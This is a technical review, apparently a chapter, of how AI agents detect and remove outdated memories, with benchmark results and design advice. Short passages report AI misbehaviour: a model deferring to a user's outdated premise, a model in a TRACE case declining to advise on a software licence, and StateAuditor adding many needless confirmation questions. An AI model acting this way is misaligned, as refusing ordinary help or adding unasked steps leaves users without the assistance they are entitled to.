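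Qwen2.5-14B was much less careful. When asked whether a neighbouring fact was still accurate, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. It made 147 deletions and 88 rewrites, although the test contained only 179 changes. No version of the fact remained in the search results for 13% of the facts, compared with 1% for GLM-4.6. Part of this damage occurred because the rebuilt version deletes contradicted facts, while Li and colleagues' method marks them as false and keeps them. A developer who uses a small model to manage notes should therefore have it mark outdated notes as false instead of deleting them.

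The stronger model did no better with short names. Both versions put the current value first for 71% of the questions. The five stored facts most similar to a statement about "Ebrard" often didn't include the one about "Marcelo Ebrard", so GLM-4.6 often wasn't given the note it needed to correct.

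## Finding notes that have become outdated without being contradicted

The replacement methods described so far update a stored fact only when a new statement gives it a different value, and often no such statement comes. Sometimes the agent can infer the change from what it has read. For example, a user who once said she lives in Seattle may ask for help setting up utilities at her new apartment in Portland, without mentioning Seattle again. In other cases, the agent has read nothing that reveals the change. If somebody moves a deadline in the planning system, the agent will keep quoting the old date until it checks the system again.

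### Implicit conflict

When a later message makes a stored belief false and nobody says so, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call it an implicit conflict. In their notation, the new message mₙ satisfies

mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬vₒ(a)

which means that mₙ, together with ordinary knowledge of the world K, implies that the attribute a no longer has the value vₒ that an old message gave it. A second condition is that no message since then has denied, corrected or retired the old value. "I moved out of Seattle" would break that condition, and the conflict would be explicit.

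In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as Seattle and the Portland utilities both bear on where the user lives. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines another. For example, a user says, "I enjoy riding a bike to work every day", and months later, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The second message is about the user's health, but it means the note about the commute is no longer safe to use. Same-fact detection might catch the Portland conflict, but it can't catch this one, because the injury and the commute are different facts.

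These inferences can be wrong. The Portland apartment might be for a daughter. In one of the paper's own Type II examples, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. This is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could just as well be on holiday in Arizona. The cycling note may also become true again once the leg heals. An agent that overwrites notes on evidence like this will destroy good ones, so it is safer to mark the old note as unconfirmed.

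### What STALE measured

The STALE benchmark, published in May 2026, has 400 scenarios, half of each type, on more than 100 everyday topics. For each scenario a language model wrote the old statement and the new one, another model's review weeded out pairs with an obvious or unconvincing conflict, and human experts checked and edited the rest. Chao and colleagues then expanded both statements into chat sessions and placed them in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, padded with unrelated sessions. Every scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist they would be:

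- a direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike;
- a question that assumes the old state, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an everyday request that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, such as a commute plan for this week.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Type I and the second for Type II. The models in the upper rows read the history directly. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the *STALE* code repository.

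| Model or memory system | Direct question | Assumes the old state | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
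| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly. When the question was worded as if the old state still held, the model usually accepted the mistake, and its score fell to 30%. Part of that drop may be deference to the user. The question comes after the injury, so a model could read it as news that the user is back on the bike. Deference doesn't explain the failures on everyday requests, where nothing suggests the old state still holds and the best model still failed about a third of the time.

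Four of the five existing memory systems scored below 10%. They all ran on the small GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with the 8.7% that model scored when given the history. Only LightMem scored clearly higher.

### Where the update gets lost

LightMem compares each new note with similar old ones and can update them, so Chao and colleagues used it to trace the failure. On the direct and presupposing questions, the 20 notes LightMem retrieved included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. They usually included the old evidence too, and for direct questions the old evidence ranked first 88% of the time.

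The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new note. In 60.5% of cases, the three old notes it recalled for comparison included the one that had just become false, but it judged that an update was needed in only 3.3% of those cases. In the rest, the model saw no conflict between the two notes, and both stayed in the store with equal standing.

Models that read the whole history show something similar. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen3.5 models. Attention from the question was far higher to both the old and the new session than to neighbouring filler. Attention from the new session to the old one was weak, which suggests that the models reconcile the two only when a question arrives. When the models answered correctly, relatively more attention went to the new session. The samples were small, at most 20 scenarios per group, and the pattern is a correlation. Still,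 it fits the LightMem result, and together they are a reason to add an explicit step that compares new information with old when it arrives.

### Newer models

Scores have risen since May, though unevenly. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) ran STALE in November on GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. Given the full history, the model scored 69.8%, with similar results on questions that assumed the old state (67.5%) and direct ones (71.5%). These figures aren't comparable with the original ones because they asked the three questions in a single conversation, so a question such as whether the user still cycles gave the model a strong hint for the ones that followed.

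Every memory system did worse than giving the model the history. HippoRAG 2, which keeps passages word for word, reached 56.5%, Mem0 48.3% and Letta, the successor to MemGPT, 36.4%. MilaMem, the team's own prototype, uses a model to look for contradictions and marks the rejected note as superseded, but it scored 56.2%, no better than HippoRAG 2, which doesn't check for contradictions. This is probably because MilaMem only compares notes with similar wording or subjects, so it wouldn't compare a note about a broken leg with one about a bike ride. An agent with no memory passed 24% of the everyday requests, so a score in the twenties on those requests means very little.

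*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only Type II conflicts, in a setting where an agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed things. With plain retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash passed 70% of the questions, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22%. Results evidently depend heavily on the model, and none of these tests covers the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

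### CUPMEM: deciding when the news arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, based on their diagnosis. It files notes under a fixed two-level scheme of life domains and slots within them, and does most of its processing before anyone asks a question.

1. When a session ends, a model extracts possible changes to the user's situation. For the cyclist, that is a broken leg, filed under health.
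2. The program collects old notes that the change might affect. It takes those in the same slot, those in slots that a model thinks the change could reach, such as commuting and exercise, and a few from a search of the whole store.
3. A model gives each collected note one of four verdicts: keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. "Cycles to work" might become unknown, since the user hasn't said how she will travel.
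4. To answer a question, the program passes on active notes as current fact and stale ones only as history. If a question relies on a stale or unknown state, the program blocks that assumption.

Similarity-based systems lack the search in the second step, which follows consequences from one part of a person's life to another. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole procedure raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%, and to over 75% even on questions that assumed the old state.

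CUPMEM did worse on everyday requests than its average suggests. It scored 32% and 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% by simply reading the history. Of the three kinds of question, everyday requests are the closest to what people actually ask, since few users ask an assistant whether their old habits still hold. A label on an old note helps when the question leads the model to that note, but when a user asks for a commute plan, the model has to realise for itself that the leg matters.

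Much of that weakness probably came from GPT-4o-mini. When Xiong and colleagues reran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II scenarios, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on everyday requests. It used about 2 million tokens per scenario, some 13 times the length of the longest history, which is a lot of computation for an assistant that may encounter one such conflict in months.

It is also unclear how far the original 68% carries over. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* describes CUPMEM as a prototype aimed at STALE. In the paper's clinical tests, CUPMEM processed the entire history because those tests lack "oracle-marked conflict sessions". The wording suggests that the original experiments told the system which sessions contained the conflict. If so, they did not test the hard part, which is noticing a change among dozens of ordinary chats.

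Xiong and colleagues' method, TRACE, postpones the check until the agent returns. One model pass lists later events that might undermine a stored statement, and a second examines each suspected pair so that a shared topic alone doesn't count as a conflict. On Type II conflicts, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 70% to 89% and the two other models' scores to just over 50%. With Qwen3.5-122B, removing the check for implicit conflicts lowered the score by 26 points. TRACE brought no consistent gain on a benchmark where users state their changes outright, so the extra reading helps only when changes are implied.

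In one of its cases, a user says he is always asleep by 10:30 p.m. Twenty-four sessions later, he mentions a new evening shift at a bookshop that gets him home around 12:30 or 1 a.m. Then his landlord offers $100 off the rent if he locks the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. The plain system had both the old bedtime and the new shift in its prompt. When asked, it correctly said that the bedtime had changed, but its advice about the gate concerned safety after dark. With TRACE, the program withheld the old bedtime, and the model advised against the deal because of the shift. In another case, TRACE retired the right note and the model had the updated fact that the user now worked on whatever tablet was available, but it still declined to say whether a software licence tied to a single machine was a good idea.

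### Recording what depends on what

An agent can avoid some of this inference by storing dependencies when it writes notes. If the note "take the 8:40 train on Thursday" links to "budget meeting: Thursday", the program can flag the train note when the meeting moves. *PACMI* (2026) builds on this idea. Its test cases contain a chain of three memories, in which the second depends on the first and the third on the second, and a related memory that is still valid and should be kept.

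Such links only cover dependencies the writer foresaw, and few writers would link a note about someone's commute to one about the state of their leg. Agents also struggle with dependencies that users have spelled out. *MEME* tests this with 100 episodes in which a change to one fact should alter others that depend on it. Six memory systems got an average of 2.9% of these dependent facts right, and 1.4% when the change should have left the old answer uncertain. Better prompts and most stronger models didn't help. Only an agent that kept its notes in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 did better, though it didn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues reused these episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, and no system got more than 3.7% of the dependent facts right after a correction. Even an agent with the whole conversation in its prompt got one of 164 right. Their grading was harsh, since an answer that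 mentioned both the old and the new value failed.

### Checking the answer instead of the notes

An answer can be wrong even when the stored notes are right, so a program can check it before the user sees it. Usually, a model lists the claims in a draft answer and compares each with the evidence. Sun and He (August 2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that this method works poorly on everyday requests because the draft rarely states the outdated assumption. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas can be entirely about Seattle without claiming that the user lives there. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, the method caught 88% of outdated assumptions on direct questions, all of them on questions that presupposed the outdated information, and 38% on everyday requests. Asking the checker to reason step by step, or giving it examples, lowered the figure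 for everyday requests to 13%.

Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and testing the draft against each change. A model proposes a change with one dated quotation for the old state and one for the new. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation comes from a single stored entry and that the quotation for the new state is later. If the draft conflicts with a confirmed change, a model rewrites the draft. Sun and He ran StateAuditor on all of STALE, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts and GPT-5.5 proposing changes and making the repairs. The pairs again give results for Type I and Type II.

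| What happened to the draft | Direct question | Assumes the old state | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.5% / 29% | 21.5% / 12.5% | 63.5% / 49% | 39.5% |
| Audit without confirmed changes | 79.5% / 67.5% | 74.5% / 57.5% | 72.5% / 60% | 68.6% |
| Full StateAuditor | 80% / 63% | 80.5% / 62% | 80.5% / 75.5% | 73.6% |

The full system gained most on everyday requests. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that identifies changes, reached only 69.2%, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation. Sun and He also report 87.9% for a version that sees all three questions of a scenario at once, which a real assistant would not.

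The date check can prove that one statement is newer than another, but not that the newer one makes the older one false. Sun and He tested it on 290 pairs of genuine statements that were in the right order, but in which the newer statement did not make the older one false, and it accepted every pair. The system also brought no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios written by another model.

The full system also rewrote about 80% of the answers when the material contained no conflict, mostly by adding a question to confirm something. Depending on the judge, 56 to 94% of these questions were unnecessary. A version that only repairs proven conflicts rewrote 3% of the answers and still scored 72.3%. Sun and He recommend that version wherever needless questions would annoy people. The checks cost about 34 cents per scenario and add about five seconds to a reply.

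### When nobody tells the agent

None of this helps if the agent never learns of the change. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a design from October 2026, gives the example of an engineering lead who tells an agent that a project called Atlas is due on 15 December. Someone later changes the date to 18 November in the company's planning system. A week later, the agent still gives the due date as "December 15", in the format the lead prefers.

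Microsoft's remedy is for the agent to store the preferred format, because the lead decides that, but to fetch the date whenever it matters from the system of record, the one place whose entry counts as true. In the guidance Microsoft cites, memory is "useful context, not automatic authority".

A source can be out of date as well. *Semantic memory for coding agents needs a history* (Dolezal, 2026) describes a case at Dosu, which sells knowledge software for coding agents. Dosu was replacing Celery, a tool for running background jobs, with another called DBOS. On 26 October 2025 a developer left the comment "Wrap as single step until we migrate it from Celery to DBOS" in the code. The code beneath it moved off Celery a week later, and Dosu removed Celery on 15 November. The comment was still there when Dolezal checked for an article published in October 2026.

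An agent that based a note on that comment would have stored a false note with a genuine, current source. The note should point to the code instead, because the code determines what runs. Dates alone wouldn't have been enough either. Dosu announced its move to DBOS on 2 September 2025, but its indexing of Slack messages stayed on Celery until mid-November, so a note that read "moved to DBOS, September 2025" would have been wrong about Slack for more than two months.

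### Rechecking before use

GitHub built this kind of check into Copilot, its coding assistant. As GitHub (2026) described it in January, an agent that learns something useful about a codebase saves it with citations to specific lines. For example, one note records that the API version must match in three places and lists the file and line numbers for each. At the start of a session, Copilot adds the most recent notes to the prompt, and the agent has instructions to read the cited lines before relying on a note. If the code contradicts the note, the agent should store a corrected version. If the code supports the note and the note is useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date.

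The company considered a background service that would tidy the notes instead, but rejected it as complex and costly at GitHub's scale. Reading a few lines when needed takes little compute, and it works even when a note is true on one branch (a parallel version of the code) and false on another. A tidied store that labeled such a note "current" would be wrong on one of those branches.

To test the check, GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In all its test cases, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the notes. These notes were fairly easy to catch because their citations were bad. The Celery comment would be harder to catch because the cited line still exists and still matches the note, so an agent would have to read the surrounding code to see the problem.

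GitHub also compared the assistant with and without memory in ordinary use. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The comparison covers the whole memory feature, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the check.

Copilot also stores personal preferences, which cannot be checked against the code. According to GitHub's documentation, it relies on the model's "best judgment" about whether they still apply.

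For other agents, the same procedure needs a few additions to each note:

1. When saving a fact that some system controls, the agent records where to look it up, such as a calendar entry or a ticket number, and the version it saw. Many systems supply a version number or tag that changes with every edit.
2. Before the agent answers or acts on the note, the program compares versions. If nothing has changed, the note stands and gets a new "last checked" date.
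3. If the version differs, the agent reads the entry and replaces the note.
4. If the system can't be reached, the agent may give the stored value only together with its source and date. In Microsoft's design, a policy decides whether it may give the value at all.

An agent booking a room for the budget meeting on Monday evening could have found the new day before Dana mentioned it if it had a pointer to the team's calendar and someone had updated the calendar.

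### Expiry dates

Checking every note at every use is wasteful, and some facts have no system to check. An expiry date limits how long the agent trusts a note without fresh evidence. If a kind of fact changes λ times a day on average, at a steady rate, the chance that a note is wrong t days after the last check is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

To keep that chance below 5%, the agent has to recheck the note within about 0.05/λ days. That works out to every three days for a deadline that moves every two months on average, and about every four months for a home address that changes every seven years.

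Redis' *Memory Lifecycle Management*, a guide to the database company's memory server, sets age limits by type of note. In one example, records of events become eligible for deletion after 30 days, and facts and preferences after 365, unless they have been used recently. About 13% of those home addresses would be wrong after a year, according to the formula. Developers can also pin notes that must never expire, such as one about a peanut allergy.

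Keeping notes that are in regular use makes sense for saving space, but it doesn't improve accuracy, because a false note that the agent consults every day never counts as unused. Copilot's rule is better for accuracy. It deletes unused notes after 28 days, and a use in which the note has passed its check may restart that period.

The table gives reasonable starting intervals for different kinds of fact. These are estimates, and a developer should adjust them to how often the facts actually change.

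| Kind of fact | When to stop trusting the note | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled event | Once the event is over, and before any booking | Read the calendar |
| A project's deadline or status | After a few days | Read the planning system |
| A rule about a codebase | When the cited code changes | Read the code |
| A temporary condition, such as a broken leg | After some weeks | Ask the user |
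| An employer or home address | After several months | Ask the user |
| A native language or an allergy | Never | No check needed |

An expired note should prompt a check before anything else. Whether the program then deletes or archives it is a separate decision.

### Events that trigger a review

A program can also check for outdated notes whenever developers merge a change into the main code, since the merge records exactly which files changed. If each note lists the files it cites, a simple lookup finds the notes to review, and no model has to run unless there is a match. At Dosu, the change of 2 November altered the code right under the outdated comment, so a note citing that file would have come up for review the same day. The removal of Celery on 15 November could have prompted a search for every note that mentioned Celery.

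Calendars and ticketing systems can often send a message when an entry changes, and the same lookup works for them. It misses changes in sources that no note cites, so it is still worth checking a note before using it when a mistake would be serious.

No system notifies the agent when a user changes jobs or gives up cycling, so the agent has to ask. The easiest time is when an answer depends on the note. For example, the agent can add one line at the top of a commute plan, "Are you still cycling to work?" StateAuditor added many needless questions, so the agent should ask only about notes that have expired or that something it has read since saving them puts in doubt.

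## Removing notes and reviewing the whole store

An agent has to stop relying on a note that has expired, failed a check or turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't always have to delete the note. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim still holds from whether a search can still find the record. Unlike deletion, archiving is reversible, so the choice between them should depend on why the note is being removed.

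### Five reasons to remove a note

| Reason | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It was false from the start | The agent wrote "Tuesday" when Dana had said "Thursday" | Correct it in place, or mark it as withdrawn if nobody knows the right value |
| A newer value superseded it | The meeting moved to Thursday | Write the new value and archive the old one with its end date |
| It expired | The meeting took place last week | Archive it, or reword it in the past tense |
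| It is useless | "User asked about meetings" | Delete it |
| The user withdrew it | Dana asks the agent to forget the meeting | Delete it and every copy |

Judging a note useless means guessing what future questions will need, so archiving is safer than deleting in all but the obvious cases. But when a user asks the agent to forget something, the agent should delete it rather than archive it. In the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, an answer given after a deletion fails if it reveals the deleted value, even while saying that the value is gone. If a meeting has only been moved, the answer can mention the old day, as in "it was on Tuesday until Dana changed it."

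A request to forget something usually describes the fact, but many stores can delete a note only by its identifier. In the tests in *LEDGER* (2026), this was true of the stores that kept plain transcripts and of the test's connection to Mem0, so calling delete with only a description removed nothing. Mem0 could still react to the user's message in its ordinary update step. With such stores, the agent has to search for every note that matches the description, including notes with different wording, before it deletes anything.

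### Retractions without a new value

Suppose that on Monday 2 March Dana writes, "Sorry, I misread the calendar, the budget meeting was never on Tuesday," and doesn't name another day, so the agent can't replace the day in its note. If it keeps the note that the meeting is on Tuesday, the store is wrong. If it deletes the note, it won't have a record in later sessions that there is a meeting whose day is unknown, or that the room it booked for Tuesday needs cancelling.

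*Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves that a store in which notes are only present or absent can't handle retractions. After a retraction, a user may ask what is true now or what they took back. If the old note is kept, a search returns it like any other and the answer to the first question is wrong, while deleting it leaves no record for answering the second. If users ask both questions equally often, such a store is wrong half the time. Marking the note as retracted solves the problem, provided the search takes the mark into account.

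Sometimes a retraction should bring back an older value. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a user who raises a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, then says a week later that the increase was a mistake. A store that overwrote the old figure can't restore it. MoM keeps each replaced value and links it to the new one, so it can go back to the earlier value. But the agent has to work out whether a retraction restores the old value or only removes the current one. If Dana says the move from Tuesday to Thursday was a misunderstanding, Tuesday is right again, but if she says Thursday no longer suits the team, the day is unknown.

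The robotics paper *REMM* (2026) makes a similar point with the example of a robot that has recorded that an object is in a bowl. From that record and the bowl's position, the robot has inferred where the object is and that its task is complete. When a new event overrides the record, the program also withdraws both inferences but keeps the bowl's position, which didn't depend on the record. The robot still has to look for the object because it doesn't know where it landed. Dana's note should likewise become "Budget meeting (finance team): day unknown. Dana withdrew Tue 3 March on 2 March 2026", and the agent should check the room booking that depended on it.

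### TEPA: withdrawing notes that stop working

Some facts change without anybody retracting them, and the agent only sees its actions begin to fail. For example, it may have noted which tool works for a certain kind of file, and one day the tool no longer does. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a store for such cases. Each note has a key for what it is about, a value, a count s of results that supported it and a count f of results that contradicted it. The program estimates the chance that the note still holds as

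q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The program withdraws a note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three results. The recent rate matters most for well-established notes, because a note with 20 supporting results and no failures would need 49 failures before q fell below 0.3. Withdrawn notes go to an archive that ordinary searches don't read, and a withdrawn value can become active again if new results support it. A new value needs three supporting results before the program considers it, and a q of at least 0.6 or a successful trial before the agent uses it.

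Zhou and colleagues tested this on streams of 160 tasks, repeated 50 times. The tasks looked alike throughout, but the correct tool changed without notice. One version of the test simulated the tasks, and the other ran real tools on data files. The table shows the success rate during the full reversal, the 40 tasks in which the old notes were wrong.

| What the agent does with its notes | Simulated tasks | Real files |
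|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Overwrites a note when another value succeeds | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Has no memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Clears its memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Withdraws contradicted notes (TEPA) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The agent did worse when it kept every note than when it had none, because it went on choosing the tool that used to work. Overwriting notes failed in the same way, because the overwriting version wrote a new note only after a success, and the agent rarely tried anything that could succeed. TEPA made most of its errors in the first few tasks after the change, before it had seen enough failures. Without the withdrawal step, TEPA fell back to 21.1%.

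No language model took part in these runs. Fixed rules turned the retrieved note into an action, so the agent always followed its notes. A language model that saw the same tool fail five times might well try another. The benchmark also supplied the key for every result, so TEPA did not have to work out which notes concerned the same fact. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 5% of the keys, success fell to 90.8%, and at 20% to 77.7%. Judging by Murshed's test with short names, a real assistant could face far more such errors.

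TEPA had less of an advantage on other tasks. On 300 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark, with DeepSeek V4 Flash answering, it scored 89.0%. A store that overwrote old values did equally well because these texts state each new value outright, while a store that kept everything scored 58.3%. In a stream of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new notes before using them scored 87.2% during the preference reversal, against 13.8% for a store that kept everything. But over the whole stream, it did no better than an agent without memory.

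TEPA scored only 4% on questions that take several steps, such as finding a person's employer and then that employer's head office, against 8% for keeping every note. On questions about single facts in very long texts, it scored zero, against 35% for keeping every note. TEPA without withdrawal also scored zero on these, so the fault must lie in some other part of how it stores or selects notes. These tests had only 20 to 100 questions each, but they show that removing outdated notes doesn't help when the search can't find the valid ones.

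Withdrawing a note also has no effect if the search still returns it, as Graphiti's default search did. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. By default, all five returned the revoked policy in their search results. The old policy outranked the new one and led agents to take the unsafe action. They then built a filter that can be placed between an agent and any store to block revoked records.

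### Deleting too much

Models often choose the wrong notes to delete. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a conversation, a correct note store from before it and the correct new notes, and had them list what to add to the store and what to delete. On average, 84.1% of the deletions listed by the 16 open-weight models were wrong, as were 78.1% of those listed by the four proprietary models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models were not consistently better.

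Some of these errors may be harmless, because the scoring counts a deletion as wrong if the old note should have stayed, even if the model wrote the same fact into a new note. But the test left out sessions in which nothing changed, where any deletion would have been a mistake. The conversations are also synthetic. Still, a store can't stay reliable if even half of these deletions lose information.

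A common mistake is deleting a whole note when only part of it is outdated. For example, if the note is "Dana works in finance, lives in Leeds and prefers morning meetings" and Dana moves to York, a model may delete it and add only "Dana lives in York", losing the job and the preference. DyadMem's maintenance prompt requires the model to write back every part of a deleted note that is still true. The model may delete without adding anything only when the user explicitly wants something forgotten.

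This rule is worth copying into any prompt that lets a model delete notes, but it relies on the model to notice every part of a note. Keeping one fact per note removes most of the risk that the model will miss something. A tool can also require either replacement text or a reason with each deletion, so that a model can't delete a note by leaving a field empty. A small model should be able to archive notes but not delete them, as ERASE's wrong deletions showed.

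### Deleted facts that come back

A deletion can also remove too little. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on a health assistant called Kicker, describes a test in which researchers deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it had left the database. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry for the itinerary reappeared. The original conversation was still there, and the assistant could extract the same fact from it again. The software has a separate function for forgetting a subject, which the researchers didn't test. That function also clears summaries, cancels waiting background jobs and moves the marker that shows how far extraction has read.

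Copies build up because a model writes new notes while looking at old ones. In a run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, and a detail from one message could end up in several of them. The storage software also keeps copies. Deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database file, backups keep deleted notes, and version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. That table is useful for undoing a mistake, but it also keeps text that a user has asked the system to forget.

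Gradually lowering the rank of old notes doesn't meet such a request either, because the right query will still find them, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes. Another survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), warns that a claim in a user's profile may remain after the conversation that supported it is gone.

A fact has to be deleted from the summaries as well as the raw records, but the method of deleting it from the summaries matters little. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared several ways of deleting a fact from a system that keeps both. Removing only the raw record left about as much of the fact in the summaries as doing nothing. Three other methods removed it completely on both models tested: summarising again from the cleaned records, dropping the affected summaries, and replacing the text with a redaction marker.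 A marker may also keep a later review from storing the fact again, as long as the marker doesn't repeat the fact.

To find the copies, the program needs a record of where each one came from. *Stashbird* (2026) stores a list of the conversations that support each fact. When a user deletes a conversation, the program removes it from those lists, deletes facts with no support left, and withholds the affected summaries from searches until a model has rewritten them. This handles deleted conversations well, but if Dana mentioned her diagnosis in two conversations and deletes one, the diagnosis stays in the store. To forget a fact, the program has to remove it from every conversation on its list.

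### Background review

The operations described so far handle one note at a time, so an agent can easily miss a contradiction between two notes written weeks apart. A background review looks for such problems by rereading the store, and often past conversations, between sessions or after a reply. Products differ in when the review runs, what it reads and how much control they leave to people.

| System | When it runs | What it reads | Who can see or undo the result |
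|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dreaming in ChatGPT | In the background | Past chats | The user sees a summary and can correct it |
| Anthropic's Dreams | When a developer starts or schedules it | One note store and 1 to 100 past sessions | The developer can compare the new store with the old one and discard either |
| Review in Hermes | After a turn, about every ten turns | The conversation so far | The user approves edits and removals |
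| Curator in Hermes | Weekly, once the agent has been idle for two hours | Records of how often the agent uses its saved procedures | The user can restore anything it archives |

OpenAI's version matters most because it serves hundreds of millions of people. The system it released in June 2026 writes a profile of the user from past chats and updates it as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT goes back to suggesting restaurants near the user's home.

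OpenAI compared three generations of ChatGPT's memory on its own tests. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the 2024 system, which relied on saved notes, recalled facts correctly 41.5% of the time. The 2025 system, which added the first version of dreaming, scored 67.9%, and the 2026 system scored 82.8%. On questions whose answers change over time, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

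These are large gains, though a quarter of the time-sensitive answers were still wrong. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't report the number of questions or whether the same model answered them for all three generations, so some of the gain may come from better models. The tests also don't show how often the review dropped or distorted a fact that the previous version had right.

Users see only a summary of what ChatGPT has stored. They can correct an entry or choose "Don't mention this again", which tells ChatGPT not to bring up a topic but isn't the same as deleting it. The announcement describes no way to restore an earlier version of the profile.

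Anthropic's Dreams, still a trial version, gives developers more control. It copies the note store and leaves the original unchanged. A model the developer chooses then edits the copy, merging duplicates, replacing outdated notes with the latest values and adding patterns it finds in past sessions. The developer can watch the process, which takes minutes to hours, then read the new store and either switch to it or discard it. Developers can also skip the review and have the changes applied automatically.

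The service charges ordinary token prices. Reading 100 sessions of 20,000 tokens once each with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $8 for input. The model works on a copy of the store, so the result presumably lacks any notes that agents add to the original during the run. Developers should therefore run it when agents aren't adding notes. They can guide the process with general instructions, but asking it to change a particular sentence usually has no effect, so that kind of change needs an ordinary edit.

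The evidence for Dreams is limited. Anthropic reports that agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks with Dreams in Harvey's own tests. The agents had learned ways around problems with file types and tools. Because this gain came from learning procedures, it is weak evidence about whether facts stayed correct.

Hermes, a program from Nous Research, ties the user's approval of an edit or removal to the exact entry that was reviewed. If the entry has changed since the review, the program refuses the edit, which prevents an old correction from overwriting a newer one. After an approval, the program lists the full text of everything it overwrote or removed.

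Nous Research's *Curator* describes a second process, which tidies skills, the saved instructions that Hermes follows for particular kinds of task. By default it uses no language model. The default settings mark a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archive it after 30, though another passage gives 30 and 90 days. The process never deletes a skill automatically. It logs each change with the earlier content so that the user can undo a single change, and a trial run shows what it would change without changing anything. A model can also merge overlapping skills, but this step is off by default because it uses tokens and makes broad changes. The program saves a copy of all skills before this step runs.

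The Curator doesn't manage notes, but its safeguards would suit a note store well, as long as users can pin notes about allergies, for example, so that they aren't archived.

### What repeated rewriting loses

Each review can damage a correct note. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact through a notebook that GPT-4o-mini maintained for itself. The user's favourite cosmetics brand was VelvetEssence, but the model recorded it as the user's preferred store for skincare products. From session 12, the only note that mentioned cosmetics named a neighbour's brand, and the agent gave that brand as the user's favourite. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 50 the notebook had 126 notes again, and the agent answered with a brand that a college roommate liked. A rewritten summary lost the same kind of fact, but in that case the agent declined to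 answer instead of naming the wrong brand.

Small losses also add up, as they probably did when Patel's model rewrote its notes after every session. If every review rewrites the whole store and loses any given fact with probability ε, the chance that the fact survives n reviews is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each review loses 1% of the facts, 74% remain after a month of nightly reviews and under 3% after a year. At 0.1%, about 69% remain after a year. The formula assumes that each review works only from the previous version. A review can restore a lost fact if it also reads the original conversation that contained it. Dreams accepts at most 100 sessions, so facts from older sessions may exist only in the notes.

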